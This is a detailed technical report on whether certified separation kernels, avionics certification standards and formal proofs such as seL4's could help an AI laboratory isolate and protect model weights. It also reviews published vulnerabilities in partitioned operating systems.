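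That certificate is a useful guide to how much work an extension takes. Neither the kernel nor the system software had changed, and the evaluators reused earlier results. Even so, they ran tests from September 2022 to March 2023, wrote new attacks on the virtualisation driver, and finished the evaluation in September 2023. The evaluation covered small embedded chips with two or four cores.

### Why the NSA withdrew the SKPP

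The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011, the same year NIAP issued the second INTEGRITY certificate. The NSA said in its notice that its work on existing evaluations had revealed difficulties with assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity on "complex commodity platforms". One document it published with the notice was titled *Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations*, so ordinary PC hardware was probably the main concern.

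The SKPP required evidence about the hardware as well as the kernel, which was feasible for one embedded card with one PowerPC processor but would be difficult for a workstation. A workstation has a far more complicated processor, a graphics card, and firmware from several suppliers, who may not be willing to share their designs. Manufacturers also replace these parts frequently, and each replacement can invalidate some of the evidence. A vendor would have to pay for an expensive evaluation of a machine that might be out of production before the certificate arrived.

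Aviation Today reports that the NSA still supported investment in separation kernels and least privilege, calling them "sound design choices for security-critical systems", and advised companies to keep consulting the SKPP when they built a kernel. But the NSA would no longer support certifying operating systems in general, and instead wanted evidence about the whole system in its actual setting.

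I think the most important lesson for an AI laboratory is the NSA's conclusion that this way of gaining assurance did not extend to commodity workstations. The NSA had good reason to want the SKPP to succeed and had run evaluations under it. A GPU server resembles one of those workstations much more than it resembles the PowerPC card, and its main processors, GPUs and network cards are more complex than anything in a workstation of 2011.

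### The argument between the vendors

The two vendors still disagreed about the withdrawal in 2020, when Aviation Today asked them whether the SKPP mattered for aircraft security. SYSGO's spokesman, Markus Jastroch, gave two reasons for the withdrawal. He said that at EAL5 and above, a system's security depends heavily on where the customer uses it, which evaluators can't take into account in advance. He also said that security takes continuing effort after a product has met the requirements. To SYSGO's knowledge, nobody had maintained the SKPP certificates in the nine years since the withdrawal, so any flaws found in that time remained in the certified products.

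Richard Jaenicke, Green Hills's director of marketing, conceded that this was "technically correct" but called it irrelevant. He said Green Hills uses the certified code as a starting point and works with customers to add features and counter new threats. For programmes that need the highest assurance, he said, it supplies up-to-date evidence to the SKPP's standard. He added that the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities had no entries for INTEGRITY-178.

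Both vendors were defending their own products, but both make reasonable arguments. Jastroch is right that a certificate from January 2011 gives no assurance about attacks published later, including the processor flaws disclosed in 2018. Jaenicke's answer may satisfy a defence customer who can inspect the new evidence under contract, but it is less useful to anyone else because no public authority has confirmed it. The lack of listed flaws in a vulnerability catalogue is also weak evidence that an expensive, closed-source product is secure, since few independent researchers get to test it.

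Jastroch's argument about the customer's setting applies equally to SYSGO's PikeOS, which BSI certified at EAL5+ largely without reference to any particular machine. This weakens SYSGO's position, although the company does renew its certificates and sends customers a security bulletin every quarter.

### A European replacement

European companies and researchers tried to replace the SKPP with something easier to reuse. certMILS, an EU-funded project that began in 2017 and included SYSGO, drafted a protection profile with a base set of requirements for the separation kernel and optional modules for other parts of the platform. The plan was for a vendor to get the kernel evaluated once, and for the builder of a complete system, such as railway or power-grid equipment, to reuse the evidence when that system was evaluated.

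This is close to what the NSA had advised, but vendors don't seem to have adopted the profile itself. BSI lists no protection profile for any of the three current PikeOS certificates, so SYSGO chose its own claims. SYSGO, at least, has reused evidence within its own products, as the NXP evaluation shows.

Certification of separation kernels continues in Europe. In April 2026, BSI's *Cybersecurity Certification EUCC-3087-2026-04-0003* (2026) covered L4Re, a separation kernel from the German company Kernkonzept, at EAL4+ under the EU's new certification scheme. The vulnerability analysis was less demanding than the one PikeOS passed.

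### From one board to a server

A laboratory that put PikeOS on a GPU server today could rely on the 2022 certificate for the kernel and system software if its processor was on SYSGO's list and it followed SYSGO's instructions. It would have to produce its own evidence for the platform package, the firmware, the IOMMU driver and any other code that ran with the kernel's privileges. If that code included the GPU driver, the task would probably be hopeless, because AVA_VAN.5 requires a methodical search for weaknesses in everything the evaluation covers, and the Nvidia driver in the GPU monitor design described earlier has 1.4 million lines.

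INTEGRITY's certificates would help less, despite their higher assurance level, because an x86 or ARM server has a different processor and board from the ones the evaluators examined. At most, they would give a laboratory some confidence in the kernel's design and in how carefully Green Hills writes software.

Updates are a further problem because a certificate applies to one exact version, so installing a patch takes the machine outside it. BSI advises asking the vendor to recertify the patched version and, in the meantime, deciding whether running it is worth the risk. Someone defending model weights against a state would almost always want the patch at once. A laboratory could reduce this conflict by keeping the certified part very small, so that it rarely needs patching, and by putting fast-changing software in partitions that the kernel does not trust.

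## What does DO-178C certification show about security?

Aviation authorities use the DO-178C standard to approve software for civil aircraft, and INTEGRITY-178 takes its number from this series of standards. RTCA, a US standards body, published DO-178C in 2011 to update DO-178B, which dates from 1992. Under *AC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a developer should satisfy every objective that applies to the software's level. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has an equivalent, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, which it has harmonised with the FAA's text as far as practicable.

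A kernel with DO-178C evidence probably has fewer bugs than most software, which helps security. But the standard is meant to catch unintentional mistakes that could endanger an aircraft, and a kernel can leak secrets without endangering the aircraft.

### The hazard sets the level

Before a developer can apply DO-178C, engineers must carry out a separate safety assessment to determine the worst effect on the aircraft if a piece of software misbehaved. That effect sets the software's level, which determines the objectives the developer must meet. The counts below come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). The last column follows *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001), whose account of DO-178B also holds for DO-178C.

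| Level | Worst effect of misbehaviour | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage, plus the requirements for B and C |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision comes out both true and false, plus the requirement for C |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement runs at least once |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
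| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

An objective is a result that the developer has to demonstrate, such as accurate and consistent requirements. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument behind these objectives in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA project for the FAA. At Level D, the argument rests on two claims: the software's requirements correctly reflect what the system's designers asked for, and the finished program meets those requirements. Higher levels mostly add reasons to believe these claims. At Level C, the developer must also check the detailed design and source code, and at Level B, someone independent has to do more of the checking.

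This argument is about correctness. It supports a conclusion about safety only because the separate safety assessment is supposed to put everything safety needs into the requirements. Holloway and Graydon point out that a developer can follow DO-178C and correctly implement bad requirements. Similarly, if a kernel's requirements do not mention secrets, a developer can meet all 71 objectives without anyone checking whether the kernel leaks them.

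Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C rarely explains why a set of objectives is sufficient. Committee members agreed that they needed nearly all the objectives, but disagreed about why, and even more about which level each belonged to. This makes it hard to say how much confidence Level A adds, even against honest mistakes.

### Testing at Level A

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is the best-known Level A requirement. A condition is a single true-or-false expression, and a decision combines conditions into one outcome. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own.

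Suppose that software should deploy an aircraft's thrust reversers only if the pilot has pulled a lever (A) and the aircraft is on the ground. The software infers that the aircraft is on the ground if there is weight on the wheels (B) or the wheels are spinning (C):

$$\text{deploy} = A \wedge (B \vee C)$$

Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: lever pulled | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Deploy? |
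|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for B, and of tests 3 and 4 for C.

Tests 1 and 2 would satisfy Level B's rule, because the decision comes out true in one and false in the other. But if the programmer had forgotten C and written $A \wedge B$, the program would pass both tests and fail test 4.

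MC/DC generally needs at least $n+1$ tests for a decision with $n$ conditions, whereas testing every combination takes $2^n$. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of decisions in five Level A avionics units from 1995 that included two with 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

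This smaller set of tests can miss errors. If the programmer had written "exactly one of B and C" instead of "B or C", the program would still pass all four tests, but it would fail when the wheels were both bearing weight and spinning, as they are on every normal landing. A tester working from the requirements would surely try a normal landing, but in less familiar code an attacker could search for a combination that nobody had tested.

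Level A testing does help against one kind of attack, a backdoor hidden in the code. Engineers must derive tests from the requirements and measure which code the tests reach. If a programmer had hidden a branch that runs only on a secret password, no test based on the requirements would reach it, and the reviewers would have to explain why it was there. However, coverage can't reveal missing code, such as a check on the length of an incoming message, and attackers often exploit missing checks. DO-178C does require tests with abnormal inputs from Level D up, which should catch some of these missing checks.

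### Why partitioning saves money

Level A work is expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. Manufacturers therefore want as little Level A code as possible.

When each function had its own computer, faults could not easily spread from one function to another, as Rushby (1999) notes in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*. ARINC 653 is meant for integrated modular avionics, in which functions share computers and a fault in one could damage the rest. Unless something prevents this, all the software on a shared computer has to meet the level required for its most critical function.

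Robust partitioning guarantees that a fault in one partition cannot corrupt another's memory or take its processor time. Suppose a computer runs a 20,000-line flight control program at Level A, a 200,000-line maintenance log at Level D, and a 10,000-line kernel. Without robust partitioning, all 230,000 lines need Level A. With it, only the flight control program and the kernel do, and the log can stay at Level D. Manufacturers could therefore run large, ordinary programs on the same computer as critical ones at a reasonable cost, which is the main commercial reason partitioning spread.

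An AI laboratory would want the same arrangement, with weight-handling code in place of flight control and research tooling in place of the log.

The manufacturer still has to show that the partitioning works, and DO-178C makes this an objective from Level D up. Developers must also show that the software's configuration data files are correct and complete, which would include a kernel's partition tables. Supporting the ARINC 653 interface is not enough, since Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, quotes a warning in the standard itself that compliance does not assure robust partitioning.

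The phrase "certified to Level A" can also mislead, because a kernel's approval for one aircraft does not carry over to a GPU server. Rushby (2001) wrote in *Modular Certification* that authorities certified aircraft as a whole and had no established basis for certifying software components separately. In 2018, Holloway and Graydon still described the FAA as approving software only for specific products. A kernel vendor can, however, offer its evidence to each new customer.

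### Writing and reading

Safety and security both need partitions to stay out of each other's memory, but safety can tolerate more. Boettcher and colleagues let each partition write only to its own memory, and read only its own memory and the messages addressed to it. Let $A_p$ be the memory of partition $p$, including the ports where it leaves messages for others, and let $V_p$ be $A_p$ plus other partitions' messages to $p$. Write $s$ and $t$ for two possible states of the whole machine, and $\text{step}_q(s)$ for the state after partition $q$ runs for one step from $s$. If the software is deterministic, the two rules amount to:

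$$\text{No unauthorised writes:}\quad \text{step}_q(s)|_{A_p} = s|_{A_p} \quad \text{for every } p \neq q$$

$$\text{No unauthorised reads:}\quad s|_{V_q} = t|_{V_q} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{step}_q(s)|_{A_q} = \text{step}_q(t)|_{A_q}$$

Under the write rule, nothing $q$ does changes another partition's memory. Under the read rule, $q$ behaves the same way in any two states that look the same to it, so it can't be using anything it isn't allowed to read.

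Safety and security both need the write rule. If the maintenance log overwrote the flight control program's memory, the aircraft could crash, and if research tooling overwrote the code that guards the weights, a thief could disable that protection. Only security needs the full read rule. The maintenance log could read the flight control program's memory without affecting the flight, but if research tooling read the weights, a thief could copy the model while everything kept working.

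A safety engineer could also accept the earlier timetable, in which A received B's unused time, because A always got at least its 40 ms and B was never short of time. Software in B could use this timetable to signal to A through timing, but that would not matter for safety. A partition that signals by emptying a cache is a safety problem only if slower memory access makes the next program miss a deadline.

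The read rule is also harder to test. An ordinary test runs a program once and compares the result with the right answer. To look for a forbidden read, a tester has to run the program at least twice, with different secrets in another partition, and check that nothing the program can observe has changed. MC/DC measures how well tests exercise the code, not whether they make this comparison. DO-178C does not require a read rule, but a manufacturer that wrote one into the kernel's requirements would have to produce evidence that the kernel meets it.

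### Malicious code in a partition

DO-178C takes into account that software at a low assurance level may be unreliable, but not that it may be malicious. A developer might test partitioning with a program that writes to a random address or never stops running. Malicious code would try one strange system call after another until something broke. A bug that requires ten unlikely inputs at once might never appear in the life of a fleet, but an attacker can supply all ten on purpose. DO-178C evidence is therefore weaker against an attacker than against accidental faults, even for the write rule, which safety also requires.

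The levels also don't reflect how easily an outsider can reach the software. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) gives passenger entertainment and internet communications as examples of Level E software. These are among the easiest systems on an aircraft for a stranger to attack, yet the developer has no objectives to meet. This is sensible as long as the partitioning around them holds against an attacker who controls them. Much of a laboratory's research tooling would also be Level E, since nobody gets hurt when a plotting script crashes. A laboratory could keep the logic of the levels, but it would have to assign them according to what a thief who controlled each component could steal.

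Boettcher and colleagues wrote that Level A of DO-178B "approximately corresponds" to EAL5. This may be roughly fair as a comparison of the amount of work, and DO-178C is stricter in some ways, since Common Criteria does not require MC/DC. But EAL5 requires evaluators to attack the product, and DO-178C does not. Vendors have treated safety and security as different markets. According to *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017), VxWorks 653 was for safety-critical systems and VxWorks MILS for security-critical ones, although newer kernels such as PikeOS aim to serve both.

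### DO-326A and DO-356A

Aviation has separate standards for protecting aircraft against attacks. DO-326A describes a security process to run alongside the safety process, and DO-356A gives methods for carrying it out. Engineers identify how an attacker could reach the aircraft's systems, judge how badly each attack could affect the flight, add protections and check that they work. DO-356A also calls for "refutation", which means trying to defeat the protections, for example by penetration testing. DO-355 covers security while the aircraft is in service.

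In Europe, EASA added cybersecurity requirements to its certification rules for large aircraft in 2020. Its guidance accepts DO-326A and DO-356A (numbered ED-202A and ED-203A in Europe) as a way to meet them.

The United States has no general rule on aircraft cybersecurity yet, so the FAA attaches "special conditions", extra safety requirements for a particular design. In August 2024, it proposed a permanent rule for engines, propellers and large aircraft. Flying's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards for Aircraft* describes large aircraft as those with more than 19 passenger seats or a take-off weight above 19,000 pounds. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval by 1 June 2026.

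In the meantime, the FAA continued to issue special conditions, including a set in June 2026 for a Honeywell upgrade of the Boeing 757-200. It did so because existing rules did not cover the upgrade's connections to outside networks, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Cyber-Security Rules for Vintage Boeing 757s* (2026). The lack of a general rule does not seem to have left a serious gap. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found in July 2026 that the FAA's current and proposed certification processes matched all the key practices it had identified for reducing cyber risk to avionics.

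These requirements deal with intelligent attackers, but only to protect the flight. Another set from June 2026, for a modified Dassault Falcon 900EX, requires protection from unauthorised sources inside the aircraft. PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026) reports that the design must prevent "inadvertent or malicious changes" to anything needed for safe flight, which extends the write rule to deliberate attacks. DO-326A covers data theft only if it could lead to an unsafe flight, so an attacker who copied a secret and changed nothing could fall outside its scope.

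| Evidence | Honest mistakes | Malicious changes | Theft of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Yes | Only as a side benefit | Only if the requirements include it |
| DO-326A and DO-356A | Left to the safety process | Yes, if they could endanger the flight | Only if it could endanger the flight |
| Common Criteria evaluation of a separation kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the vendor's claims |

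Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills told Aviation Today that the SKPP had much stricter security requirements and testing than DO-326A, and that software certified at EAL5 or above had a head start on meeting DO-326A. He was promoting his company's product, but the first claim is plausible for a kernel alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because DO-326A covers a whole aircraft, including the connections and maintenance equipment through which an attacker might get in. A laboratory would need both strict kernel testing and a whole-system assessment, since a well-tested kernel is of little use if a thief can get at the weights through a maintenance port.

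## What have mathematical proofs of separation established?

A tester can try only some attacks, whereas a proof covers every possible sequence of actions, as long as its assumptions hold. Rushby's *Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) illustrates the difference with a case from the Anderson Panel's report. After expert attackers broke into a large system, its owners spent 10 to 15 person-years repairing it and made more than 250 changes. Attackers then broke into the repaired system in less than one person-week.

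Researchers have proved separation properties for several kernels. The proofs vary in strength, partly because some cover the kernel's code and others cover only a model of its design.

### Noninterference

The property that most of these proofs aim at is noninterference, which means that nothing done in one partition changes what another can observe, except through permitted flows. The formal definition compares two runs of the same machine. Let $\alpha$ be a sequence of actions, each performed by one partition. Write $\text{run}(\alpha)$ for the machine's state afterwards and $\text{obs}_v(s)$ for everything that partition $v$ can observe in state $s$. Let $\text{purge}_v(\alpha)$ be the same sequence without the actions of partitions that may not send data to $v$. The machine satisfies noninterference if, for every $\alpha$ and every $v$:

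$$\text{obs}_v(\text{run}(\alpha)) = \text{obs}_v(\text{run}(\text{purge}_v(\alpha)))$$

In words, $v$ can't tell whether the forbidden partitions did anything at all.

This definition does not work for a system with a guard. Suppose that partition W holds model weights, G is a guard and T runs research tooling. The flow policy lets W send to G and G send to T, but W may not send to T directly. Consider four actions:

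| Step | Action | Kept by the plain test for T | Kept by the intransitive test for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W puts an answer in G's inbox | No | Yes |
| 2 | G checks the answer and copies it to T's inbox | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | W puts a block of weights in G's inbox | No | No |
| 4 | T reads its inbox | Yes | Yes |

The plain test deletes both of W's actions, so G has nothing to copy and T reads an empty inbox instead of the answer. The machine therefore fails the test even though the guard worked correctly. Adding a flow from W to T would fix this, but it would also let W bypass the guard.

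Intransitive noninterference solves the problem by deleting fewer actions. To decide what to keep, go through the sequence backwards with a set that at first contains only $v$. Keep an action if its partition may send to any member of the set (every partition may send to itself), and add that partition to the set. Calling the result $\text{ipurge}_v(\alpha)$, the requirement becomes:

$$\text{obs}_v(\text{run}(\alpha)) = \text{obs}_v(\text{run}(\text{ipurge}_v(\alpha)))$$

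In the example, step 1 stays because G acted after it and could have passed something on to T. Step 3 is removed because G did nothing afterwards, so T must read the same thing whether or not step 3 happened. If a kernel bug let W write the weights directly into T's memory at step 3, what T reads would change and the machine would fail this requirement.

Intransitive noninterference requires W's data to go through the guard, G, but a guard that copied every message without inspecting it would still satisfy this property. A laboratory therefore needs a separate argument that G makes good decisions.

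If the timetable is fixed in advance, it is enough to prove that each step obeys the write rule and the read rule from the comparison of safety and security above. Induction then extends the result to all sequences of steps, of any length.

### Separability and the Greve–Wilding policy

Rushby tried the two established ways of verifying a kernel on a toy example that only had to isolate its users, and found that neither was adequate alone. His alternative, proof of separability, was to show that each user's view of the shared machine is indistinguishable from having a private one. Let $\varphi_c$ be a function that extracts partition $c$'s private machine from the state of the shared one. Whenever $c$ is running, two equations must hold:

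$$\varphi_c(\text{step}(s)) = \text{step}_c(\varphi_c(s)) \qquad \varphi_d(\text{step}(s)) = \varphi_d(s) \quad \text{for every } d \neq c$$

The equation on the left means that $c$'s program gets the same result as it would on its own computer. The one on the right means that nothing changes for any other partition. Rushby gave similar conditions for input and output.

These conditions describe complete isolation, but most real systems have channels between partitions. Rushby dealt with this by "cutting the wires", which means the verifier removes the permitted channels from the model and tries to prove that the remaining system is completely isolated. If the proof succeeds, the permitted channels were the only ones.

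Greve and Wilding (2003), in *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy*, put the permitted flows into the theorem itself. They worked at Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, and the policy is often called GWV after them and Vanfleet of the NSA. They divide memory into segments, and the flow policy lists which segments may affect each segment $g$. Let $D$ be the segments on $g$'s list that belong to the partition now running. For any two states $s$ and $t$ in which the same partition is running:

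$$s|_D = t|_D \;\wedge\; s|_g = t|_g \;\Rightarrow\; \text{next}(s)|_g = \text{next}(t)|_g$$

Suppose $g$ is T's inbox, and its list contains only G's outgoing buffer. While W runs, $D$ is empty, so the inbox's next value can depend only on its current value, and W cannot write to it. While G runs, the inbox's next value can also depend on G's outgoing buffer, but not on the rest of G's memory.

Greve and Wilding then used this theorem to prove that a firewall works. They assumed that only the firewall could write to the protected partition, that it could write to just one segment there, and that it never put sensitive data in that segment. The proof checker ACL2 confirmed that a partition that starts without sensitive data never acquires any, however long the machine runs. MILS designers want this kind of argument, which combines a proof about the kernel with a separate proof about a guard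 to guarantee a property of the system.

An AI laboratory would have trouble defining "sensitive", however. Greve and Wilding suggested marking each byte and treating a computed result as harmless only if all its inputs were harmless. A model computes every answer from its weights, so this rule would block every answer. The laboratory would need another rule, such as a limit on the total volume of output, and would have to prove that its guard enforced that rule.

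Rockwell Collins verified its AAMP7 processor against the GWV policy. The AAMP7 enforces partitions in microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. Green Hills used a version of the policy for INTEGRITY-178B, as Raymond Richards described in a 2010 book chapter. The INTEGRITY proof is about an ACL2 model of the kernel, and people compared that model with the C code by hand. If they missed a discrepancy, the code could still have a bug even though the proof is correct.

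### seL4

The seL4 proofs close that gap. seL4 is an open-source microkernel, a kernel that leaves as much as possible to ordinary programs. Engineers can configure it as a separation kernel. Researchers in Sydney finished the main proof in July 2009.

That proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's C code does only what a mathematical specification allows. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026), who leads the Sydney group, lists problems this rules out, including stack overflows, out-of-bounds array accesses, hijacked control flow and crashes. Attackers usually take over kernels through bugs like these.

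A kernel could correctly implement an insecure specification, so the researchers also proved that the specification enforces integrity (no program changes data without permission) and confidentiality (no program learns data without permission). The confidentiality proof uses intransitive noninterference. Confidentiality does not automatically carry over from the specification to the code, because the code could make any choice the specification leaves open depend on a secret. The researchers had to remove such choices from the specification before the proof could apply to the code.

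The compiler could also introduce errors when it turns the C code into machine code. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the group has checked the compiled kernel against the C code for 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) and 64-bit RISC-V processors, so users of those processors do not have to trust the compiler.

Heiser puts the original functional correctness proof, which covered 8,500 lines of C, at 11 person-years, excluding reusable tools. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the original effort at about 20 person-years. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 24 for every line of C, and the collection of proofs has since grown to well over a million lines. At Heiser's rate, verifying the 1.4-million-line Nvidia driver would take about 1,800 person-years. Heiser thinks effort grows with the square of the specification's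 size, so the real figure could be much higher.

The kernel's developers have to extend the proofs to each type of processor. This table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements:

| Processor | C code correct | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Not yet |
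| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in 2026. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the proof was difficult because data belonging to virtual machines and floating-point programs can stay in the processor's registers after a switch to another program.

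On x86, which many GPU servers use, seL4 has been proved correct but not proved to keep secrets. The verified x86 version also can't host virtual machines. Researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute, are adapting seL4 to run inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors, which is close to the arrangement the opening section suggested for weights. Those processors are x86, the family for which seL4's proofs are weakest.

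An even bigger limitation is that the proofs apply only to a single processor core. seL4 has a multicore version in which one kernel serves all the cores, but it is unverified, and the seL4 developers do not expect it to satisfy strong intransitive noninterference. They are now verifying a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028. Server processors have dozens of cores, so a laboratory using seL4 today would have to leave most of them idle or run a kernel without the proof.

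### Bugs in the assumptions

The seL4 proofs assume that the processor works as its manual describes and that the kernel's boot code and small amount of assembly code are correct. They also exclude the IOMMU, so there is no proof that seL4 stops a GPU from using direct memory access to read another partition's memory. The model does not include time, so a partition that learned a secret by timing its own memory accesses would not violate the theorem. Heiser's group is working on proofs about timing and a better model of the IOMMU.

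Some of these assumptions turned out to be false. The proofs had assumed that cache operations and register switching worked, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a flaw in each that affected verified versions. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough authority over memory could crash the whole system by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped. On Arm processors running virtual machines, the kernel failed to save and restore one register, so one virtual machine could overwrite a value that another was about to read.

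The same release fixed a much worse flaw in an unverified x86 version, which let a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it together run any code with the kernel's privileges. An attacker could use the flaws in the verified versions to crash the system or corrupt one register, but not to take over the kernel. Three bugs are too few for a firm comparison, but the proofs seem to have made a real difference.

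Proofcraft found some of the bugs in that release while extending the proofs. The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting several of the issues.

Even if every assumption held, a correct kernel would deliver the weights to T if an engineer had configured it to let W send there. Faulty memory chips can also undermine a correct kernel, as in Rowhammer attacks, where a program flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. The proofs do not cover software inside the partitions. A thief who took control of the program in W could read the weights there, and the kernel would only limit where the thief could send them.

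### Muen and PikeOS

Muen, an open-source separation kernel from Switzerland, has a weaker proof but runs on more relevant hardware. It supports 64-bit Intel processors with several cores and uses the IOMMU. Its developers wrote it in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for automated proof, and proved that the code has no run-time errors, such as out-of-bounds accesses. This rules out many of the bugs attackers look for, but it does not show that Muen's partitions satisfy noninterference.

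For PikeOS, the EU-funded EURO-MILS project built a model of the kernel's security policy in Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker that the seL4 researchers also use. EURO-MILS (2016) also produced general models of separation kernels, including one that allows interrupts on a single core and one for multicore processors. The project linked its policy model to PikeOS's functional specification, which describes what the kernel does at its interfaces. This chain of proof is much shorter than seL4's, so a programming error below those interfaces could break the policy without contradicting the model.

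### AI assistance with proofs

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because the proof assistant Isabelle rejects invalid ones. A model's mistakes therefore waste time but don't make a false theorem look true. People still have to check that the theorem states the property they want proved.

General-purpose models have struggled to prove theorems about seL4. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both failed to prove a theorem that a person had proved in three steps. Small models trained on seL4's own proofs do better. Zhang and colleagues trained one with about 7 billion parameters that proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems.

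He and colleagues had a model of similar size suggest one proof step at a time, while Isabelle's tools repaired faulty steps and discarded dead ends. This system proved 77.6% of its test theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer, Isabelle's existing automated prover. It did best on easy theorems. The theorems it proved accounted for only 36.2% of the lines in the human-written proofs, and it proved about 20% of theorems whose proofs ran to more than 10 lines.

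He and colleagues also report a 71.1% saving in expert effort, but they simulated this by giving the system the opening lines of finished human proofs and recording how much it needed before it could complete the rest. An engineer working on a new kernel would have to decide what to prove and then find those opening lines. Neither team timed people at work, so neither result is a measured reduction in person-years. Larger models trained in the same way might do better.

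A laboratory could benefit sooner by keeping the code it wants to verify very small. Heiser reports that most components of LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, have fewer than 500 lines, and that early trials suggest automated tools can verify components of that size. A guard that only checked the format and volume of a model's output might be small enough for these tools to verify.

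## How have certified kernels and partitioned avionics fared under attack?

The best-documented flaws in partitioned systems were in network software and gateways that ran outside the kernel. This supports the MILS idea of trusting as little code as possible. But there is little public evidence about certified kernels, and kernels do have flaws, such as the one in seL4's unverified x86 version.

### A remote shell on INTEGRITY

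In March 2019, public databases listed several flaws in software for INTEGRITY, Green Hills's general-purpose operating system, which is distinct from the certified INTEGRITY-178. The flaws were in Interpeak's remote shell, a program for sending commands to a machine over a network. NVD's *CVE-2019-7713*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that can corrupt the shell's memory or crash it. Other entries, including *CVE-2019-7711* (2019) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, describe leaks of memory addresses. Such a leak may do little damage alone, but it can help an attacker who can corrupt memory, since they often need to know where things are stored.

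All these entries concern INTEGRITY 5.0.4, and each fault was in the shell. According to Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview*, network software on the current INTEGRITY-178 runs outside the kernel and without its privileges. An attacker who took over a similar shell there should therefore control only one partition. A laboratory would have to keep remote access tools out of any partition that held plaintext weights.

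### URGENT/11

In July 2019, the security company Armis announced 11 flaws in IPnet, a network stack (the software that handles a machine's network connections) from Interpeak. IPnet was part of VxWorks, Wind River's real-time operating system. Armis' *URGENT/11* (2019) reports that VxWorks runs on more than 2 billion devices. IPnet mishandled certain unusual or malformed packets, and some of the flaws could let an attacker run code on a device over the network without a password.

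That October, Armis (2019) extended the warning to six more operating systems that had supported IPnet, including INTEGRITY. An advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update E)*, lists INTEGRITY versions from 2003 to 2006 and reports that Green Hills had contacted affected users.

Products from several competing vendors had the same flaws because they shared one component. RAND requires eight independent layers of security at SL5, and two kernels from different companies would not be independent layers if both relied on the same network stack to keep attackers out.

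Certified editions did better than ordinary ones. Armis (2019) initially said that the flaws did not affect versions designed for certification, such as VxWorks 653, Wind River's partitioned system for aircraft. CISA's *Wind River VxWorks (Update A)* (2019) said that the certified edition of VxWorks 653 MCE 3.x was not affected but that the ordinary edition "may be affected", and CISA's later advisory lists the ordinary edition as affected. Customers therefore couldn't tell from a partitioned product's name whether it had the flaws. CISA doesn't explain the difference, but a vendor has a good reason to leave a large network stack out of an edition that it must certify line by line. A laboratory that needed full networking might have to add that code itself and lose the benefit of the certificate for that part.

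Customers were also slow to install fixes. Armis estimated that 97% of the affected industrial devices were still unpatched in December 2020. Armis sells security for such devices, so it has an interest in high figures, but even a much lower share would have left many machines open to publicly known attacks.

### Green Hills's clean record

Jaenicke told Aviation Today that the public catalogue had no entries for INTEGRITY-178 or its multicore version, tuMP. The 2019 entries don't contradict him, because they name the general INTEGRITY system, not INTEGRITY-178.

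An empty record of published flaws shows little when few outsiders test a product. Suppose a kernel has ten flaws, and outsiders have a 2% chance of finding and publishing each one. The chance of an empty record is then $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. If many outsiders studied the kernel and raised the chance to 30% per flaw, the chance of an empty record would fall to $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%.

Armis counted only 13 catalogued vulnerabilities in VxWorks over 32 years, and then published 11 more at once. Some of the new ones had been in the software for up to 13 years. Someone who judged VxWorks by its short list of known vulnerabilities in early 2019 would have been far too confident in it, even though it was much more widely available than INTEGRITY-178.

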